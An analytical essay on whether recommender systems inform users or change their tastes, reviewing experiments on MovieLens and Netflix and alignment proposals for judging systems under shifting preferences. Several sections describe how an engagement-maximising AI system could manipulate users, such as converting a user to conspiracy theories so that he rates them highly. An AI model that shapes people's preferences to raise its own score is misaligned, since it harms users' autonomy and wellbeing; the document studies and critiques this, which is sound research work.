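Some shoppers seem to use recommendations as information. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with a retail recommender and attributes the recommender's benefits mainly to helping people find products they value more. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports an online experiment in which ratings helped people when they agreed about which product was best. When their tastes differed, ratings didn't help but algorithmic recommendations did. Judging recommendations by whether people end up with the product that suits them assumes that the recommendations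 don't change what suits them.

### Why MovieLens could miss a change in taste

In the MovieLens surveys, users' expectations of a film changed before they had watched it, so the change can't have come from a habit formed by watching that film. This is good evidence that recommendations change beliefs, but the experiment would probably not have detected a change in taste.

The experiment could not detect a new taste for a whole genre because each user had films in all three groups. If the recommended westerns gave a user a liking for westerns in general, she would watch more westerns from the control group too. If her viewing rose from 1.2% to 1.7% of control films and from 3.0% to 3.5% of recommended ones, the difference between the groups would still be 1.8 percentage points. To detect her new taste, the researchers would have had to compare users to whom the site recommended many westerns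 with similar users to whom it recommended none.

Users' ratings after watching don't show whether recommendations informed them or changed their tastes either. On average, these ratings matched the ones users had said they expected, and the errors were larger when users had felt less sure. This suggests that people answered the survey sensibly. But the ratings could also have matched if users' tastes were changing and they knew it, because they would have revised their expectations too.

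Watching a film can also change what a person expects from other films. Aridor and colleagues used 1,128 descriptive tags to measure how similar films were to each other. By this measure, the films closest to *John Wick* are two of its sequels and *The Equalizer*. Suppose a user expects two similar films to be worth 6 each to her. She is equally unsure about both, and her beliefs about them have a correlation of 0.5. If the first turns out to be worth 8, she expects 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 from the second, and the variance of her belief about it falls by a quarter.

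She may then watch several more films of this kind, and her viewing history will look like that of someone who has acquired a taste for them. The researchers found evidence that watching a film changed people's beliefs about similar films, but no evidence that a recommendation alone did. This fits the idea that people have to try things to learn their tastes, while a recommendation mostly tells them about one film.

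### The Netflix experiment

MovieLens is small and has no commercial reason to keep people watching. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on Netflix, where its authors all worked. The experiment covered about 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommendation algorithms in use at the start. The other got every improvement Netflix released during the 60 days, such as new model designs and changes to the weight given to plays and thumbs-up ratings.

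Both groups therefore had a mature, personalised recommender. The experiment measures the effect of two months of improvements, not the effect of having recommendations at all.

| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
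| Titles that users gave a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

Concentration here is the sum of the squared shares of all titles, the same index that Lévy-Garboua and colleagues used for musical styles. Netflix recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often and mostly replaced them with moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

The index covers all viewers together, so it doesn't show whether individuals watched a wider range. Suppose one viewer prefers thrillers and another prefers comedies, and each splits her time equally between the two genres. If the system learns their preferences and each then watches only her favourite, each viewer's index doubles from 0.5 to 1, but their combined index stays at 0.5. Netflix users did play slightly more titles each, but those titles could have been more alike.

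The shift towards moderately popular titles doesn't require any change in taste. The researchers' explanation is that a recommender has little data on less popular titles, so it recommends hits when it can't predict what a person would like. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. People with fixed tastes would then get different recommendations and watch different things.

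The experiment doesn't rule out taste change, however. The effects on viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days, as they might if people were developing new tastes. But Netflix kept adding improvements to the updated recommender, which could also have made the effects grow. To separate these explanations, Netflix could have given both groups the same recommender after 60 days and checked whether they still watched different things. Even then, a lasting difference might only mean that one group had discovered more titles it liked.

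#### More viewing by people who would rather not watch

The paper also contains a model in which better recommendations increase engagement while making some users worse off. Each title has a true utility U for the viewer, and watching nothing is worth 0. When she chooses, she adds a bonus b to the recommended title's utility. She picks the title with the highest total, or nothing if every total is below 0. If the system doesn't identify her favourite title, it recommends a hit instead.

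Suppose b is 2 and an improvement lets the system identify the favourites of two viewers, each of whom prefers a moderately popular film to the hit.

| | Viewer who watches either way | Viewer who would have watched nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of her favourite | 3 | −1 |
| Utility of the hit | 2 | −4 |
| Choice when the system recommends the hit | Hit, worth 2 | Nothing, worth 0 |
| Choice when it recommends her favourite | Favourite, worth 3 | Favourite, worth −1 |
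| Change in utility | +1 | −1 |
| Change in number of plays | 0 | +1 |

Measuring success by the number of plays misses the first viewer's gain and counts the second viewer's loss as a success. In this model, every additional viewer is in the second viewer's position, because if her favourite had been worth more than 0 to her, she would have watched something even with the old recommendation.

The effect on users as a whole depends on how many people switch to something better. Suppose the improvement leads 30 people to switch, who gain 1 unit of utility each, and draws in 10 others who lose 1 each. Total utility rises by 20, and there are 10 more plays. If only 5 people switch, there are still 10 more plays, but total utility falls by 5.

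Whether the second viewer loses depends on what the bonus represents. The researchers describe it as a simple way to model how recommendations reduce the effort of searching. If the viewer's utility of −1 already includes the effort of a search that the recommendation spares her, and the saving is worth 2, she ends up 1 better off. If the bonus is only a pull on her attention, as with temptation, her plays would be the same, but she would have been better off turning off the television.

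Aridor and colleagues call the rise in engagement the key test of whether the new recommendations were better. Their model gives a reason to want other evidence, and they also looked at whether people finished titles and liked them. Users with the updated recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) and gave more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of played titles that were watched that long fell slightly, and so did the share that got a thumbs-up. The researchers suggest this was because people played extra titles they were less keen on. After allowing for the extra plays, they couldn't establish whether the remaining titles were better or worse matches than before.

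### When a displayed rating changes the answer

The MovieLens survey hid the site's predicted ratings, which could have influenced users' own ratings. In 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues reported three laboratory experiments on how seeing such predictions affects the ratings people then give. In two of them, participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it. The third examined how each participant's ratings changed when the experimenters raised or lowered the predictions by different amounts.

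People's ratings moved towards the predicted ratings they had seen, roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters had shifted those predictions. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Unlike the users in the MovieLens surveys, these participants had already watched the programme when they rated it, so they didn't need the prediction to learn what it was like.

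Suppose a viewer would have rated a programme 5, but she sees a prediction of 8 and her rating moves 30% of the way towards it. She rates the programme 5.9, so the prediction appears to have been wrong by 2.1 points when it was wrong by 3. A platform that shows users its predictions and then measures their accuracy against those users' ratings can therefore seem more accurate than it is.

This is evidence that recommenders influence ratings, but a changed rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed taste. The viewer may have enjoyed the programme as much as she would have anyway and been unsure which number to give it. Or the high prediction may have put her in a good mood and made the programme more enjoyable that evening. Her taste changed only if she went on to enjoy similar programmes more. To find out, experimenters could show her another episode a month later without a prediction and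 ask her to rate it.

Anchoring might also explain part of the MovieLens result. A user who had seen a prediction of 4.5 stars on the home page could have repeated that number in the survey without believing it. But users' expectations also predicted which films they went on to watch, and most people wouldn't watch a two-hour film just to be consistent with a survey answer.

### Does enjoyment stay the same with repetition?

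If recommendations only inform people, their average enjoyment of a kind of item should stay level as they consume more of it. Standard bandit algorithms are built on the assumption that it does. Leqi and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) by recommending comics to online workers, who gave feedback after each one. They treated each category of comic as one option in the bandit problem and found that people's enjoyment of the categories did not stay level.

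This result is a problem for any system built on the assumption that enjoyment is stable, and it is consistent with the Paris music experiment, where ratings fell in the second half of the session. But satiation could explain the result without any lasting change in taste, and people may also have grown tired of rating comics.

An experiment that varies the order of the comics could help distinguish satiation from a change in taste. One group would see ten political cartoons in a row, and another would see the same ten spread among other comics. If the first group rates them lower, repetition has reduced its enjoyment. If both groups give similar ratings to new political cartoons a month later, the cause was satiation. A difference that lasted the month would point to a change in taste.

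In *Exploring the Longitudinal Effects of Nudging on Users' Music Genre Exploration and Listening Preferences*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked people to use a tool to explore a new music genre in four sessions over six weeks. The tool started some people with a playlist close to their usual music and others with one closer to the new genre. The starting playlist affected how personalised a playlist people chose in the second session, but the effect faded later.

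Over the six weeks of Liang and Willemsen's experiment, the tracks that people played most on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre they were exploring. Liang and Willemsen treat this as some evidence that preferences changed, and it is valuable because it covers listening outside the experiment. But a listener who discovered that she already liked the genre would also have played more of it. And since people chose the genre themselves, some might have moved towards it without the tool.

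The fading effect of the starting playlist suggests that the effect of one push from a recommender may not last. It doesn't show what would happen if an app pushed in the same direction every day, as Dean and Morgenstern's model of drifting tastes assumes. The small-steps study by Nonnemaker and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it measured people's affinity for the new genre when the recommendations ended, not months later.

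### What simulations can add

Because few researchers can watch a platform and its users influence each other for years, many simulate the process. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step, a simulated customer follows a recommendation with a set probability and otherwise chooses for herself. The system periodically retrains on the resulting purchases. In the simulation, this loop made individuals' purchases more diverse but concentrated total demand on fewer products.

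*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and reached a different conclusion about individuals. People who followed more recommendations still had more diverse consumption than people who followed fewer. But at any given rate of following recommendations, individual diversity fell over time.

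Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that listeners who rarely follow recommendations go from hearing 18 artists a month to 12, while those who often follow them go from 21 to 15. Comparing the two groups at the end would suggest that recommendations add three artists, even though each group's total fell by six. Anyone who studies a real platform at a single date could miss such a decline.

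The same numbers also leave the cause of the decline in doubt. Barlacchi and colleagues report that how often the simulated people followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not how it changed over time. Much of the decline may therefore come from how the simulated people choose for themselves.

#### The assumed listener

When a simulated listener chooses for herself, both papers use a logit formula. Her utility for item i is

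V = c + G × ln(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + random noise

Here c is her average number of interactions, s is the item's total popularity so far, and λ sets how much she likes rare items. G is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if she has consumed all the items in her history equally often and approaches 1 if she has concentrated on a few.

This formula has no term for a taste for jazz or any other kind of music. The term c is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which one she picks. The remaining terms depend on how popular the item is and how uneven her history has been. A jazz fan and a pop fan with equally uneven histories would be equally drawn to any given song, apart from the noise. They pick different songs mainly because they choose from different lists. In both papers, 40% of a person's list comes from items popular with everyone, 40% from her past favourites and 20% from items she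 hasn't tried.

The formula also builds in some of the concentration that the simulations measure. If λ is 1, there is no noise, and the logit takes its simplest form, a listener with G at 0.5 is about 3.7 times as likely to pick a song with 99 past plays as one with none. With G at 0.8, she is about 15 times as likely. Each time she picks the popular song, it becomes more attractive to everyone. The 2025 paper also uses the average of G to measure individual diversity, so the quantity it reports as a result also helps determine people's choices.

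Barlacchi and colleagues call their formula a structured null model, meaning a baseline more realistic than random choice or pure popularity. It can serve as one, because researchers can use the same simulated users to compare how much different recommendation algorithms concentrate demand, or to test which results depend on retraining. But the simulations can't show whether recommendations change real people's tastes, because Barlacchi and colleagues decided in advance how choices respond to past consumption. If they had given listeners fixed tastes and Bayesian beliefs, they would have simulated taste learning instead.

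Both papers cite Zeng and colleagues, who found that predictions about diversity change significantly when simulated users follow a different decision rule. One could choose among such rules by fitting each to the first half of a real listening history and seeing which best predicts the second half. But the rule that predicts best might do so for the wrong reason, because learning and habit can produce similar listening records.

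Experiments on real users haven't settled the effect on diversity either. The Netflix paper cites a Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that personalisation spreads total consumption more widely, while Barlacchi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that recommendations narrow individuals' listening. Both effects can occur together. Suppose three listeners all play the same two artists until an app leads each to a different favourite, which she then plays exclusively. Each person's listening narrows from two artists to one, while the total widens from two to three. A narrower history could mean that a listener's tastes had narrowed, or that she had found what she liked and stopped exploring.

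### An experiment that could decide the matter

An experiment that separates information from taste change needs random exposure, ratings after consumption, and then a long period without recommendations. Suppose a music app recruits listeners who rarely hear jazz and randomly divides them into two groups. For eight weeks, it includes jazz in only one group's recommendations. It then recommends nothing to either group for three months.

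Everyone rates a random selection of jazz tracks before the eight weeks, immediately after them and again after the three months. The tracks must be new to the listeners, and everyone must hear them in full, including people who have lost interest in jazz. The app must also hide its predictions, or the ratings might only reflect those predictions.

The table shows what the group that heard jazz would do compared with the other group. The sizes are invented, and the first row assumes that people had underrated jazz before they heard it.

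| What the recommendations did | Jazz plays after eight weeks | Ratings after eight weeks | Ratings after three more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed people whose tastes stayed fixed | Higher | No difference | No difference |
| Created a lasting taste for jazz | Higher | 0.5 higher | 0.5 higher |
| Created a habit that fades | Higher | 0.5 higher | No difference |
| Caused satiation | Lower | 0.5 lower | No difference |

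Plays alone can't distinguish between the first three rows, and they might not after the break either, since a listener who has learned that she likes jazz will still know it three months later. The researchers should also compare the spread of ratings in each group, in case the recommendations polarised people's tastes.

Such an experiment needn't be large. Suppose that listeners' scores for individual tracks vary around their own averages with a variance of 4, as in the earlier examples, and that each listener rates ten tracks each time. The change in her average rating between two sessions then has a variance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, apart from any change in taste. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each is about

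15.7 × variance / (difference)²

To detect a difference of 0.5, the researchers would need 15.7 × 0.8/0.25, or about 50 people in each group. If they skipped the ratings at the start, they would have to compare different people's averages. Differences in those people's tastes would raise the variance from 0.8 to 4.4, and each group would need about 276 people. Both figures assume that jazz changes everyone's taste by the same amount, so a real experiment would need more people.

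Keeping people in the experiment would be harder than recruiting them, and the average ratings would be misleading if listeners who disliked jazz dropped out. Listeners who discovered they liked jazz might also keep playing it during the break, which could sustain a habit that would otherwise have faded. To test for this, the researchers could randomly ask half of each group to avoid jazz for the three months and compare their ratings with those of the other half, who could play whatever they wanted.

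A platform might also be reluctant to switch off recommendations for so long, since people given chronological feeds in other experiments used their apps substantially less. A less disruptive version would withhold only jazz and keep recommending everything else. MovieLens already surveys people's expectations and collects their ratings, which is much of what a film version would need. It would still have to randomise which genres different users see, persuade them to watch films they hadn't chosen, and then stop recommending those genres for a few months.

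## Which preferences should count when preferences move

Suppose researchers have run such an experiment and know exactly how ten weeks of jazz changed one listener's tastes. In January she valued a pop song at 6 and a jazz track at 4. In March she still values pop at 6 but values jazz at 8. Whether the app benefited her depends on what happened in between.

### Ten weeks of jazz

She plays 20 tracks a week, so she heard 200 jazz tracks in the ten weeks and will hear another 800 in the next 40. Otherwise she would have played 1,000 pop songs in those 50 weeks.

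If jazz was worth 8 to her all along and she had only expected 4, each track gave her 2 more than a pop song would have, so the year of jazz is 2,000 better for her than a year of pop. She preferred pop in January only because she was wrong about her own taste, and she would have chosen jazz if she had known. Her informed preference is therefore the one that should count, apart from whatever she gives up to discover it.

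That drawback arises because the app couldn't know in January that she would like jazz. Listeners who turn out to dislike it would waste far less time finding out from a trial of a few tracks than from ten weeks of listening. How long the trial should last is a practical question, and everyone can agree on its purpose.

Now suppose jazz really was worth only 4 to her in January, and its value rose steadily to 8 as she listened. It averaged 6 over the ten weeks, the same as pop. The table shows how much better or worse the year of jazz is than a year of pop, depending on which preferences count.

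| Preferences that count | If her taste changed | If she learned her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had in January | −2,000 | −2,000, because of a false belief |
| Those she has as she hears each track | +1,600 | +2,000 |
| Those she has at the end | +2,000 | +2,000 |

If her taste changed, these figures conflict, and no further fact about jazz would show that she was wrong either in January or now.

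### Earlier preferences and later ones

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in formal terms. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts in steps and earns a reward for each. In their version, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the system's actions can change θ. If θ₀ is her state of mind at the start, θₜ her state at step t and θ_H her state at the end, the system could maximise any of these totals:

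- initial: Σ R(step t, judged by θ₀)
- real-time: Σ R(step t, judged by θₜ)
- final: Σ R(step t, judged by θ_H)

They correspond to the three rows of the table. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and conclude that each can either reward influence people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it does very little.

The case for judging an app by a user's initial preferences is that it then seems to have no incentive to change her, because it gets no credit for what she comes to like. But it would also keep serving preferences she had outgrown, such as by playing her the same bands at 40 that she liked at 14. It may even have an incentive to change her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judges by his initial preferences pushes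 him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

Judging each moment by the preferences she has at the time avoids that result, and it seems fair, since she is the one listening. But an app can then raise its score by making her easier to please. In another of the 2024 examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first he rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he rates seeing them at 100. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many steps come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

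A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, since 10 is better than −100. But it would also show people clickbait, which raises their engagement now and lowers their trust in the recommendations later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account. Shortening the horizon therefore prevents some kinds of bad influence but introduces others.

The best argument for later preferences is that people judge better with experience. A listener who has heard 200 jazz tracks knows more about jazz than she did in January. But if her taste changed, judging the app by her later preferences would vindicate whatever it recommended. After ten weeks of jazz she prefers jazz, and after ten weeks of pop she would still have preferred pop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly objects that satisfying a preference that a system induced differs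 from serving a commitment that a person holds with good information, endorses on reflection and can still revise.

### Agreement before and after

One way to stop an app from creating a user's approval of it is to require that she approve both before and after her preferences change. The 2024 paper traces this idea to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Pettigrew replied that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and proposed requiring her approval beforehand as well.

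Carroll and colleagues extend this to every state of mind the system could bring about. A policy is acceptable only if

expected total judged by θ ≥ expected total from doing nothing, judged by θ

for every such θ. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for some θ without making it worse for another.

If the listener would play pop without any recommendations, jazz fails this test, because by her January preferences it is worth 2 less than pop. Soul music would pass if it were worth 7 to her both before and after. But the test is very strict, because if the app could also turn her into someone who hated soul, that possibility alone would rule soul out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only acceptable policy may be to do nothing.

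They also give an example that counts against any rule based on ratings alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she rates nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on ratings has to treat both cases alike. But many people who would condemn the conspiracy theories would approve of the nudge, so the difference must come from something else, such as what Diana wants to be like.

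### What she would want if she knew everything

If ignorance explains the conflict between a person's preferences, the natural standard is what she would want if fully informed. This standard gives the right answer when she has learned her taste, and under it a new preference doesn't count just because she has come to have it.

Nobody can observe a fully informed person. Carroll and colleagues discuss Roderick Firth's theory of an ideal observer, who would have to be omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". No app can put its users in either state and survey them. An app might instead try to correct their choices for ignorance and bias, but it would need to know which choices were biased.

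Information may also fail to settle the question. Suppose the listener knows in January that jazz is worth 4 to her now and will be worth 8 after ten weeks. She has all the relevant facts and still has to decide whether to become a jazz fan. Pettigrew suggests that a person in this position should use a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves. If she gives her January self a weight of w and her March self the rest, a jazz track is worth

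4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Pop is worth 6 to both selves, so jazz is better if w is less than one half. With equal weights the two are tied. The method makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues warn that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if she reconsiders them at every decision.

The average also assumes that a point of enjoyment means the same in January and March. By March she may be giving higher scores for the same enjoyment. If only the order of the numbers matters, as in standard utility theory, the average is meaningless, and we know only that she used to prefer pop and now prefers jazz.

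### Choices not marked as mistakes

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid the scale and judge welfare directly by choices. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. They say this is the most discerning standard that never overrules a choice. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argues that it respects choice without relying on possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

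The listener picked pop over jazz in January and jazz over pop in March, so under the standard, neither genre ranks above the other. This is more sensible than the result under the simple definition of preference, which would class her as indifferent based on the same choices.

The standard becomes more informative if the analyst first excludes choices that other evidence marks as mistaken. If the analyst excludes her January choice because she had hardly heard any jazz, and her remaining choices all favour jazz, then she unambiguously chooses jazz. If she knew jazz well in January and her taste then changed, neither choice was a mistake, and the standard again gives no ranking. The proposal is attractive because it gives an answer when she has learned and none when two sets of well-informed preferences conflict.

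The result then depends on which choices count as mistakes. In January she made the best choice she could given what she believed, so someone might reasonably deny that it was a mistake. But if not knowing one's own taste makes a choice a mistake, the analyst would have to discard nearly everyone's first choices among experience goods. Letting a jazz playlist run on a tired evening, as a covers-band singer did, might also be a mistake, but that requires a judgement about temptation. A company whose app earned more from jazz would have a motive to classify pop plays as mistakes. Because the rule requires "never", one stray choice that the analyst fails to discard can remove a ranking that a hundred others support.

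### Preferences about preferences

Two listeners can have identical logs, and even identical ratings, as their tastes shift from pop to jazz, yet feel differently about the change. One had been meaning to get into jazz for years. The other wanted to spend the time learning songs for her band, and is annoyed that pop now bores her by comparison.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no analysis of what caused a shift can tell these cases apart, because the app caused both shifts and only one was welcome. They conclude that a recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, while one that preserved his dislike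 would leave him with a preference he doesn't want.

People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own efforts to learn or gain experience, and object to changes that somebody else causes without their permission. Ashton and Franklin call these attitudes preference-change preferences. Such preferences would explain why Diana might accept a nudge from a trainer she had hired and resent the same nudge from an app that sold gym memberships.

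Meta-preferences are less informative when people are learning their tastes than when their tastes are changing. A listener who asks an app not to change her tastes might still be delighted to discover that she had liked jazz all along, because the discovery wouldn't change them. Or she might dislike hearing anything unfamiliar. To follow her wishes, the app should ask separately whether she wants to try new music and whether she wants her tastes to change.

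Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that they can also change, for example through a chronic illness. A recommender could therefore persuade a listener to want new tastes and then change her tastes with her approval. Judging the change in her meta-preferences would take a preference about those meta-preferences, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues report the economist David George's reply that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change too, he argued, people can still assess the result as long as the two don't change together. That helps with ordinary changes of taste, but a recommender that was good at persuasion might well change both together.

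Many people will also have no view about whether they should come to like jazz. If an app asks, they may make one up.

### A penalty on changing tastes

Computer scientists have tried to build limits on influence into the recommender itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise an app for moving a user's preferences away from shifts they consider safe. Their first safe baseline is no change at all. The other is the way her preferences would have developed with random recommendations, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system maximises the total over time of

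value now + ν₁ × value by her initial preferences + ν₂ × value by her random-feed preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each baseline counts. A track therefore scores well only if she would also have liked it without the app's influence.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes move towards what they expect the feed to offer. A system trained only for long-run engagement scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their random-feed ones. A system trained with the penalty and equal weights on all three scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. It did much better by the two sets of preferences it had not influenced, but its engagement score was about 30% lower.

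The penalty still worked when the system had to learn from logs how users' tastes change, but the researchers deliberately chose a setting where a recommender gains from manipulation. They also warn against using the initial baseline alone, because people don't want an app that actively keeps their preferences the same.

The test simulates users who know their own tastes, so it can't show how the penalty affects someone who is still learning hers. We can see that effect in the listener's numbers. With both weights set to 1, a pop song always scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. The table shows a jazz track's score in March, assuming that a random feed would have raised her taste for jazz only to 5 if her taste is the kind that changes.

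| What happened | Score of a jazz track | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 | Pop |
| She learned, and the app knows jazz was worth 8 in January | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | Jazz |
| She learned, but the app infers 4 from her January choices, and a random feed would have played too little jazz for her to find out | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | Pop |
| The same, but a random feed would have played enough jazz | 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 | Jazz |

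If the app treats her January choices as evidence of her tastes, the penalty can keep her from music she has always liked. This is likely in practice, because the method infers preferences from choices and assumes a known relationship between the two. Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean a hidden cause of behaviour in the moment, which would include what she expects as well as what she enjoys.

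The random baseline helps to some extent, because a few jazz tracks may be enough to reveal a taste, whereas a habit usually takes many to form. A random feed would therefore help listeners discover tastes more than it would form habits. But in a catalogue with hundreds of genres, it would rarely play any one of them.

### Bounded influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with fixed limits. They consider influence on preferences inevitable and often welcome, and want to restrict how much of it a system exerts. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t. The influence of a recommendation policy π, compared with a reference policy π₀, is

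Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

where d measures distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

The gap between her preferences and those she would have had under the reference policy must never exceed δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must not exceed a budget B.

Suppose her taste for jazz changes with exposure, and the reference policy plays no jazz, so jazz would have stayed at 4. Playing jazz raises its value by 0.4 a week. If δ_max is 2, the app has to stop after five weeks, when jazz is worth 6 and she is indifferent between the genres. By then the weekly gaps from 4 add up to 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 2.0 = 6. If B is 20 and her new taste lasts, each further week adds 2, and the budget is used up seven weeks later. After that, the app can stay within the limit only if her taste for jazz goes back to 4. Even a small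 lasting change eventually uses up any fixed budget, so the budget would have to depend on the length of the period.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each date. If δ_max is 2, a jump of 2 in a single week would be allowed, while a drift of 0.1 a week would exceed the limit in week 21. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

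Measuring influence by averages can also miss changes in taste. Suppose a policy is equally likely to raise her value for jazz from 4 to 7 or lower it to 1. The average is still 4, so the measured influence is zero, even though the policy is certain to change her taste by 3.

#### Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. For music, the reference could be a friend with a large record collection, who would have played the listener some jazz anyway. The app could play her a lot of jazz without using any of its budget if that friend were adventurous, but hardly any if the friend owned only pop records.

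They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. A strict limit would then protect the addiction. Whichever reference an app uses, it can't observe what would have happened to a particular person under that reference. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes this point about recommenders in general. Randomly giving some listeners the reference feed would show the average difference between groups, but not how far any one listener had moved.

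#### How a cap blocks discovery

The limits cause a different problem for a listener who is still learning what they like. Kanwal and Tran's model separates beliefs from preferences, so in principle a discovery need not count as influence. But the beliefs they include are about the world, and it isn't obvious where a belief about one's own taste would fit. Beliefs and preferences are also both hidden. When an app can't observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

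Suppose a listener would have chosen jazz over pop one time in ten in January, and does so eight times in ten in March. Her probability of choosing jazz has risen by 0.7, whether her taste changed or she learned what it was. If the limit on that rise is 0.3, the app has to stop playing her jazz in both cases. A cap on preference change therefore also blocks discovery when the system can't distinguish learning from a change in taste, and it most restricts people who were most wrong about what they like.

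Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate but lets it correct errors where there is good evidence. They mention their finding that students changed their educational preferences after learning that some of their beliefs were false. Such a correction meets this limit but could break a cap measured by behaviour. Since a policy must satisfy every limit, the cap would then rule out the correction.

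A short trial would be a sensible exception. Suppose the app plays the listener three jazz tracks and asks her to rate them. Her ratings should average about 8 if jazz was worth 8 to her all along, and about 4 if it is worth 4. With the variance of 4 between tracks used in the earlier examples, the average of three ratings would typically be within about 1.2 of the true value, so the app could usually tell the two cases apart. The trial would barely change her taste, because if her taste rises by 0.4 for every 20 tracks, three tracks add only 0.06. The app could then exempt her from the cap if her ratings were high from the start, and keep it if they began low and rose with exposure.

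This works only if she hears the tracks in full and no displayed prediction influences her ratings. It also works badly for music that takes practice to enjoy. If she needs ten weeks to hear what the musicians are doing, her ratings will climb from 4 to 8 just as they would with a habit. Stigler and Becker would call this a gain in skill rather than a change of taste, but the cap still has to treat it as one or the other.

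### Asking the listener

An app could leave the decision to the user. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people what a film contains so that they can avoid it. They also suggest that the app tell users which preferences it has inferred. If it wrongly inferred a love of 1970s musicals, the user could correct it, and the app would treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

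Asking for a user's consent before trying to change her tastes respects her meta-preferences, and it allows changes that a cap would forbid. For example, the man who wishes he liked mushrooms could agree to try a series of mushroom dishes. If the user says no, that is a reason for the app to stop, however much changing her mind is expected to increase engagement.

But the app would have to specify what it is asking. In January it could offer either to find out whether she likes jazz or to give her a taste for it, and it may be unable to predict which would happen. She can't judge well either, since someone who hardly knows jazz can't say what it would be like to love it. If the app asked about every recommendation, she would soon agree without reading the question, but asking only once, when she signed up, would let her initial preferences govern everything that followed.

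Controls have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues reported that users often don't use them, so most people would get the default, which the platform chooses. Correcting a profile works best for someone who already knows her tastes. A listener who has hardly heard any jazz will probably agree when she sees "you don't like jazz" in her profile. Ashton and Franklin don't test their proposals on users, so it is not known how much these problems matter in practice.

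Some of these problems would be smaller if consent were temporary. The app could offer the listener three jazz tracks as a trial, which she can accept without knowing whether she will like them. If her ratings start low, it could ask whether she wants to spend ten weeks acquiring the taste, then ask at the end whether she is glad she did. If she says yes both times, the change meets Pettigrew's condition, even though she preferred pop in January.

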